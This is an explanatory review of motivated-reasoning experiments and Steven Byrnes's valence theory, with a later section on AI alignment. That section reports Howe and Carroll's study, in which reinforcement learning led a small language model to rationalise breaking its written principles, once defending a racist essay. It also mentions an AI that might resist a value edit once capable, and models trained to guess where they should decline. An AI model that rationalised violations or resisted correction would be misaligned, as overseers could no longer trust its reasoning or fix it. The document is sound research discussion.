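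Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that findings on climate opinion could equally come from people who reject unwelcome facts or from people who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, build on a formal analysis by Little to argue more generally that someone who is confident because of a wish responds to new information much like someone who is confident because of earlier evidence.

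But a purely rational learner should not care about the order in which evidence arrives. If L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly two independent pieces of evidence favour a claim, then:

log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + log L₁ + log L₂

A rational learner who adds up evidence should reach the same total in either order, and a wish that carries no information should not change it. Byrnes predicts that both the order and the wish could matter, because a wish that comes first can change how a person handles the evidence that follows.

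### Experiments that try to isolate the wish

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, used a logic puzzle that only about 20 percent of people usually solve. They gave 44 students a questionnaire on how strong and changeable their emotions were, and told each student whether they had scored high or low. Some students then had to test the claim that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone with a low score had died early. The others tested the same claim about high scores.

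Each student saw four cards, one per person, with a score on one side and an early or late death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". To test the claim about low scores, a student had to turn over "low" and "late death", the only cards that could prove it false, but most people overlook "late death".

Among students whose own score was supposed to be deadly, 46 percent chose the right pair of cards, compared with 10 percent of the others, which is below the one in six expected from guessing. This fits Byrnes's model of brainstorming well. The threatened students wanted the claim to fail, like a red team attacking someone else's widget, so they looked for the card that could refute it.

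Disbelief might also explain the result. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 35 percent of people solved a version of the puzzle when they had reason to doubt the claim and were told to disprove it. Perhaps students found the claim less plausible when it was about people like themselves. They had little evidence about their own life expectancy, so wanting the claim to be false seems the more natural explanation. An experimenter would need to measure how plausible each student found the claim to separate the two explanations.

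Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, did measure prior beliefs. In four studies with 4,010 participants in total, some people rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results, which provided an impartial benchmark, and others rated it afterwards. Because a surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a study, a difference between the groups would not by itself show motivated reasoning. Celniker and Ditto therefore also modelled participants' prior beliefs and preferences, and found that each biased the ratings independently of the other.

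This is better evidence for motivation than a gap between left and right alone. But people came to the studies with their preferences already formed, and prior beliefs are hard to measure exactly. If the measure missed part of what someone believed, the effect of that belief could be mistaken for an effect of what they wanted.

### Good news and assigned sides

Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, found a limit to wishful thinking. Participants guessed the answers to factual questions, such as how many children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each guess had to be a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The source of the message was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to judge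 which.

Because they had considered both directions equally likely, the message gave them no information about its source. A rational participant should therefore trust good and bad news equally, whatever they believed beforehand. On average, participants did so, rating good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news across about 5,700 judgements, with a standard error of 0.7. But they rated news that favoured their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had done better than expected in the experiment 8.5 points more likely.

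Little and Nunnari tested whether it matters when people learn which party supports a proposal. In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans read about proposals from state ballots. They learned which party's politicians supported each one either before or after reading an argument about it. People were about 12 points more willing to vote for a proposal when their own party supported it than when the other party did. If party loyalty had distorted how they read the argument, this effect should have been larger when they learned of the support first. It was 0.8 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

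The second experiment, also with 1,500 people, randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against a proposal. Participants read four pieces of information about the proposal and wrote an argument, with a bonus if theirs was judged more persuasive than another participant's. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour ended up 7.1 points more willing to vote for the proposal than those arguing against. When they learned it beforehand, the gap was 4.7 points wider.

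Selective attention may explain part of the extra gap. About half of it appeared while participants were still reading, and those who knew their side in advance made more use of information that helped it. But the researchers devised both analyses after seeing the data. In the memory test they had planned, people who knew their side were not significantly better at remembering helpful information.

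Neither Thaler nor Little and Nunnari set out to test Byrnes's theory, so what follows is inference. Both sets of results could fit a theory in which what people want affects their beliefs only through attention. Thaler uses "valence" to mean how good or bad news makes people feel, which is closer to Byrnes's hedonic tone. In Byrnes's account, pleasant news is more believable only when a person wants to avoid doubting it, and few people would lose friends or self-respect over a survival rate. Someone who has to argue for a proposal has a reason to look for helpful facts, and can start earlier if they already know their side.

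Thaler's other results are harder to explain this way. Participants had no more evidence to choose from on questions about their party than on questions about leukaemia. If attention caused the bias, it must have affected what they remembered or thought of while judging the message, which Thaler did not measure. The persuasion theory explains the contrast more directly, because people have to defend their party and their abilities to others. Rigoli's model can also explain it, because believing in one's party may bring rewards of its own, while a high survival rate is good news whether or not anyone believes it.

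The lack of an order effect in the first experiment is also awkward for Byrnes, who expects motivated reasoning to be common in politics. The proposals were fairly neutral, with supporters and opponents in both parties, so participants may not have cared enough. Kim found in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* that when nothing provoked their emotions, partisans were persuaded by unwelcome as well as welcome information. This fits a bias that depends on how much people want a conclusion, but Byrnes gives no way to predict how much wanting is enough.

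If wants act through attention, they should have their clearest effect when people choose what to read. Herd cites a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues (2009) that found an odds ratio of 1.92 for choosing agreeable over disagreeable material. He estimates that bias in judging evidence typically moves ratings by 8 to 16 percent, and that bias in memory ranges from about 10 percent to none, or is even reversed. This pattern suggests that wants do act through attention, but the measures are not directly comparable. People may also choose agreeable articles because they honestly expect them to be better.

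### Experiments on the halo effect

Byrnes discusses a study by Finucane and colleagues (2000), who asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People tended to see a technology as either safe and useful or dangerous and useless, especially when they had to answer quickly. In another experiment, participants who read that a technology had large benefits also tended to rate its risks lower. The researchers argued that in real life, riskier technologies should generally be more useful, because nobody would keep using something dangerous and useless. They concluded that people were consulting a general feeling about each technology.

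Byrnes accepts the results, which he says have replicated, but suspects that some participants took "beneficial" to mean good overall, and so rated how much they approved of the technology. Time pressure would make this misunderstanding more likely. A study could test this by asking for something more definite, such as the number of deaths a technology causes each year, and paying people for accuracy. If Byrnes is right, the link between people's judgments of risk and benefit should weaken.

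The more the result comes from misunderstanding, as he suggests, the less it supports his own claim that valence affects how people classify things.

Other halo experiments concern people. Simon and Read describe one by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which a teacher with a French accent behaved either warmly or coldly towards students. Participants who saw the cold version found him less physically attractive and his accent more irritating, though his looks and accent were the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected these judgments, and said that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. Both coherence theory and Byrnes's account predict that a general impression will spread in this way. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could test whether impressions also spread between traits that are neither good nor bad.

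Thaler's result may also bear on the halo effect. People generally like things they call "true" and dislike things they call "fake". If valence strongly affected how people sorted messages into these categories, good news should have seemed more likely to be true. Byrnes could reply that valence hardly matters when people judge whether something is true, as with "bird" and unlike "cult", but he has no rule for telling which categories valence affects.

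A halo is not always an error, as Byrnes notes, citing Murphy and colleagues (1993). Someone's ratings may go together because the real traits do, so researchers need to know how closely the traits are correlated before they can call the ratings mistaken. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied officers' ratings of air cadets and judged the correlations too high, and too similar to each other, to be accurate.

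### The missing measurement

These experiments recorded ratings, votes, card choices and memories, from which the researchers inferred motivation. None measured valence in Byrnes's sense. Little and Nunnari also controlled what everyone read, which let them test the effect of order cleanly but removed the freedom to choose one's evidence, the main way bias enters in Byrnes's account. A more direct test would randomly assign people a reason to want a conclusion and let only half of them choose what to read. Byrnes's theory predicts a much larger bias in that half, while Rigoli's model predicts a bias in both.

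Even that would test the role of attention, not whether a single brain signal exists. To test for the signal, researchers would need to record a candidate while people reasoned and see whether it fell just before they turned away from an unwelcome argument.

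## What the theory implies for AI and for arguments about AI

The valence series grew out of Byrnes's work on AI safety. In 2022 he finished a fifteen-post series, "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", about a possible future AI of human-level generality (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) that would learn and decide by algorithms similar to the brain's. His announcement of the last post, *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished* (2022), describes such an AI as different from any known algorithm but as having much in common, in the ways that matter for safety, with "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In such systems, an actor proposes what to do, a critic estimates how good the proposal is, and a world-model predicts what will happen. The critic's estimate corresponds roughly to the valence guess.

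Anyone who built such an AI would also have to write its reward function, the code that takes the place of innate drives. Byrnes expects the wrong code to produce an AI that does not care whether people live or die. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he still calls the choice of code an open problem.

### Editing what an AI likes

The valence series names one earlier post as its companion on AI, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). There Byrnes imagines someone who hears the person they most admire say that the moon is wonderful. If the concept "moon" then has a strongly positive valence in their brain, they will gaze at the moon, perhaps collect moon-themed cards, and oppose anyone who wants to blow it up. Byrnes proposes editing an AI directly to give a concept such as "human flourishing" the same strongly positive valence.

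Developers would first train the AI until it understood human language well enough to have a concept of human flourishing. They might then play it videos in which people say "human flourishing", record which of its artificial neurons became active, and study those neurons to check that they had found the right concept. Finally, they would edit the critic so that this pattern of activity produced a very high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero. The AI would then prefer plans that matched its concept.

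Byrnes chose this concept over "I am being helpful" because developers could only locate the second concept by catching the AI being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way.

Byrnes admits that the plan has many weaknesses. The developers might pick out the concept of a person saying "human flourishing" instead of the concept of human flourishing itself. They would have to make the edit after the AI understood the concept but before it could resist. An AI that valued only human flourishing might neglect to recharge its batteries, so it would also need to learn to like useful steps, and it might then pursue those steps at the expense of people. Since valence also affects categories in Byrnes's theory, the AI might even start to count the steps as flourishing. The concept could also stop being coherent as the AI learned more, and Byrnes does not know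 what the AI would then decide to care about. He called this the least bad plan he knew.

The plan also depends on the weighted sum. The thought "human flourishing is about to end" contains the liked concept, so a simple sum would make it appealing. Byrnes noticed the problem in 2023 and suggested in a footnote that the brain treats such a thought as a sequence in which the good thing is first present and then absent, making its valence negative. His June 2026 revision of the valence series relies mainly on innate drives to explain such reversals. If that is right, editing one concept may not be enough to make an AI want to protect people, and developers would have to build something like those drives too.

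*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) praises the plan as more specific and practical than most, and calls it neglected. Byrnes has become less hopeful. At the end of 2025, he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the plan had severe problems that might not be solvable. He particularly disliked how it clashed with continuous learning, because developers would install a desire once and then hope it survived everything the AI learned afterwards.

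The learning rule for the valence guess shows one way the desire could fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit gives "human flourishing" a valence of +10, that the learning rate is 0.1, and that the AI always follows this thought with one of valence 0. The guess falls to 3.5 after ten repetitions and to 0.4 after thirty. Developers could freeze the edited value, but then it could not adjust when the AI's concept of flourishing changed.

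Byrnes's other idea is to write a reward function that imitates human social instincts, such as compassion. He worries that these instincts have good effects only in agents that think at human speed and live in a human society where no one is too powerful. He now sees the two plans as points on a single spectrum, all of which he dislikes.

### Whether an AI would reason with motives

Byrnes argues that an AI that badly wanted people to flourish would not deliberately deceive itself into believing that they already were flourishing, though it might be tempted to believe it. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and train themselves to believe it was the moon, because they would judge that plan by their present values and find it unappealing.

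A reader replied that people do this all the time. For instance, people who value "peace and harmony" often end up merely avoiding conflict, which makes it harder to resolve. If someone points this out, they judge the criticism by the same shallow value and reject it. They never plan to deceive themselves, so Byrnes's argument about deliberate plans does not apply to them. His account of motivated reasoning does, because it requires only a series of small choices about what to think about.

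Byrnes argues that motivated reasoning would be hard to keep out of any capable AI. If an AI can use all its intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, its wants will influence what it looks at, and it will be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning for the same reason people are. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that an AI without this ability will ever do innovative science at human level. His example of such an AI is GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading language model at the time. He considers the argument "pretty watertight".

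Byrnes thinks this bias would not necessarily matter much. He argues that a clever enough AI would see that accurate beliefs are useful and would learn habits that correct for the effect of its desires on its beliefs, much as people can.

Charlie Steiner, who had commented on drafts of the series, doubted that the problem was so fundamental. He suggested that an AI's evaluation could have "adjustable knobs", so that the thought "the widget fails" would count against a plan when the AI was choosing one and as progress when it was looking for flaws. He also thought an AI could become completely absorbed in a hypothetical situation, which would have been too dangerous for human ancestors with tigers nearby.

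Byrnes answered, with low confidence, that this probably wouldn't work. People often plan and look for flaws at the same time, and he suspected this mixture is important. An AI would also have to decide how much time to spend on each, so it would need a common measure of their value. He thought learned habits could handle this more flexibly than rules written by programmers. He also thought a successful version of Steiner's idea would be almost the same as an AI with good habits. Another reader proposed rewarding an AI for success in forecasting tournaments. Byrnes liked this, but only as one motivation among several.

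### The test of 2026

AI has since done innovative work in mathematics. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old geometry problem. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that another OpenAI model then solved ten problems, for less than $2,000 each, after at least a decade without progress on their main questions.

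Whether this refutes Byrnes depends on how one classifies the new models. Their developers start with a language model and use reinforcement learning to reward long chains of written reasoning that end in correct answers. This teaches the model which lines of thought to pursue, and many such models can also choose what to look up. But the network usually stays fixed while the model works, so unlike a brain, it does not keep learning from what it chooses to read.

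These models seem closer to the AI that can direct its own thinking, and an earlier remark by Byrnes supports this reading. In a 2023 comment on his alignment plan, he wrote that people might make "RL things built out of LLMs", meaning reinforcement-learning agents based on language models. He expected these to be more capable and less safe than plain language models, and thought his plan might become relevant to them. So the theorems do not refute his claim about GPT-4, but they weaken his argument, because an AI can evidently direct its thinking in some ways but not others and still do original mathematics.

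Byrnes had also guessed that methods based on language models would plateau before AGI. At the end of 2025 he acknowledged that they had not yet plateaued. In another discussion he stressed an AI's ability to figure out an unfamiliar domain as it goes, and said that no particular task tests this well, since the AI may already know how to do it. This worry is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test with any list of achievements.

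His theory also predicts little motivated reasoning in mathematics, because a program can check a formal proof and reject it if motivated reasoning has led to an error. A better test would use questions where a model can be rewarded without being right.

### Experiments on models that rationalise

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to behave in ways that conflicted with instructions it would receive later. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as explaining how to rob a bank. In the others, they rewarded it for recommending either safe or risky options, or either immediate or delayed payoffs. Over ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers with reasoning for each training question, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train it.

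They then tested the model on about 60 new questions per setting, with written principles that demanded the opposite of what it had learned. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and gave more strained reasons for breaking them. It once justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the essay would make people angry and so help combat racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and these scores rose in all five settings. When a researcher independently scored 50 examples, 27 scores matched Gemini's exactly and 46 were within one point.

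The design has an advantage over studies of people's existing politics, because the researchers chose the model's motivation. The bias followed the reward: the model explained away instructions to take risks after they rewarded safe choices, and instructions to be safe after they rewarded risky ones. The rationalisations could also be persuasive, since a small model that checked the answers sometimes approved a violation only after reading the reasoning.

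The evidence is still limited. Howe and Carroll used one small model and ran each experiment once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary. In most settings, their main prompt also asked the model for its own answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer. With a stricter prompt, the trend usually remained but was less smooth. They also doubt that a leading laboratory would train a model entirely on examples that conflict with its principles.

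The result resembles motivated reasoning in people, but the mechanism may differ from the one Byrnes describes, because this model had no separate valence signal that kept or dropped each thought as it arose. The experiment also concerned obedience to instructions and did not test whether the model's beliefs about the world had changed. Language models could be more vulnerable to motivated reasoning than brains are, because reinforcement learning changes the same network that earlier learned to predict text, while in Byrnes's account reward cannot directly change the brain's world-model.

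However, some errors that follow such training don't come from motivated reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline questions, even unanswerable ones. A model can learn to guess simply because guessing sometimes earns a reward. The survey finds mixed evidence on whether models invent more facts after the full course of training.

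### Values after long reflection

Some proposals for safe AI assume that people would largely agree on values if they thought for long enough. One, called coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI do what humanity would want after such reflection. Byrnes doubts that the answer is well defined. In his account, people reflect by having thoughts, and each thought's valence affects which thoughts come next. Someone who comes to like a new way of reasoning will use it to judge later questions, so their conclusions may depend on the order in which they consider questions. People also differ in how strongly they feel innate drives such as compassion or the desire for revenge.

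One reader expected more agreement, arguing that much bad moral reasoning is inconsistent or rests on confusion about the world, and should disappear as people learn more. The reader offered to bet a thousandth of their future wealth on the broad outlines of morality in 2100 or 2200. The exception was a future in which people mainly use greater intelligence to rationalise what they already believe.

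### Herd's estimate of bias in debates about AI risk

Seth Herd thinks motivated reasoning already affects people who study AI risk. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, he argues that they are especially prone to it because they get little or no feedback on whether their forecasts are right. The bias could go either way, since one person may want a bright future and another may be proud of facing the possibility of doom.

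The halo effect may add to the problem. A commenter on the valence series suggested that people who like the orthogonality thesis (that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal) will tend to like instrumental convergence (that agents with different goals will seek similar means, such as power). The two claims usually appear on the same side of an argument, so approval can spread from one to the other.

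Herd also thinks that how people frame a question influences their answer. In 2022 Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and put the chance of one at about 5 percent, which he later raised to 10. That year Nate Soares listed three things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, and put the chance of one above 90 percent. Each list makes the outcome that depends on it look unlikely.

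To estimate the combined effect, Herd assigns a multiplier to each of eight stages at which bias can enter. The first four stages concern a person's own thinking, and the last four concern the people they trust. Each multiplier shifts the odds toward what the person already believes or wants.

| Stage | Very careful about bias | Careful in choosing evidence | Typical | Motivated, in an echo chamber | Basis |
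|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | Studies for the typical figure |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 | Studies, except the first figure |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Studies, loosely, for 1.1 |
| Others' framings | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Guess |
| Others' selection | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | Guess |
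| Others' evaluation | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 | Mostly guess |
| Others' memory | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Guess |
| All eight multiplied | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 | |
| After adjustment | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 | Guess |
| A warranted 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% | |

For the typical thinker, the eight multipliers give 9.01. Because biases do not always push in the same direction, Herd reduces this with a guessed correlation of 0.7. He describes the step as multiplying the total by 0.7, but his figures apply it only to the part above 1:

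1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) = 6.6

Odds of 6.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 86 percent, where an unbiased reading of the evidence would have given 50.

Most of the inputs are guesses. The studies Herd reviews directly support only three of the typical thinker's figures, those for the person's own selection, evaluation and memory of evidence, and the support for memory is weaker. With the same adjustment, these three alone would raise 50 percent to 66. The rest of the rise to 86 comes from his guess about framing and the assumption that other people's biases roughly double the effect at each stage. He invites readers to substitute their own numbers.

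Even the figures from studies do not translate directly into changes in belief. Suppose each article a person reads shifts their odds by a factor of 1.2 towards the side it supports, and the person chooses agreeable articles 1.92 times as often as disagreeable ones. The bias then multiplies the odds by about 1.8 after ten articles and about 3.2 after twenty, so a single multiplier cannot represent the effect of selection. Herd points out that experts may have read all the main arguments anyway, so for them selection would mostly affect which arguments they take seriously.

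The estimate covers confirmation bias from every cause, including honest differences in starting beliefs, so it does not measure the influence of valence. It also does not easily explain the largest disagreements. Herd's second column is his caricature of an average scientist. If two such scientists saw the same evenly balanced evidence and were biased in opposite directions, their odds would differ by a factor of 2.3 × 2.3, or about 5. The odds implied by Carlsmith's 10 percent and Soares's 90 percent differ by a factor of 81. Either their biases are much stronger than those of Herd's scientists, or they disagree for other reasons as well.

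Herd leaves out another effect he thinks is important. When people adopt the opinions of experts they respect, and others then adopt theirs, the same judgement gets counted several times. He recommends that people give two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that accounts for what others think.
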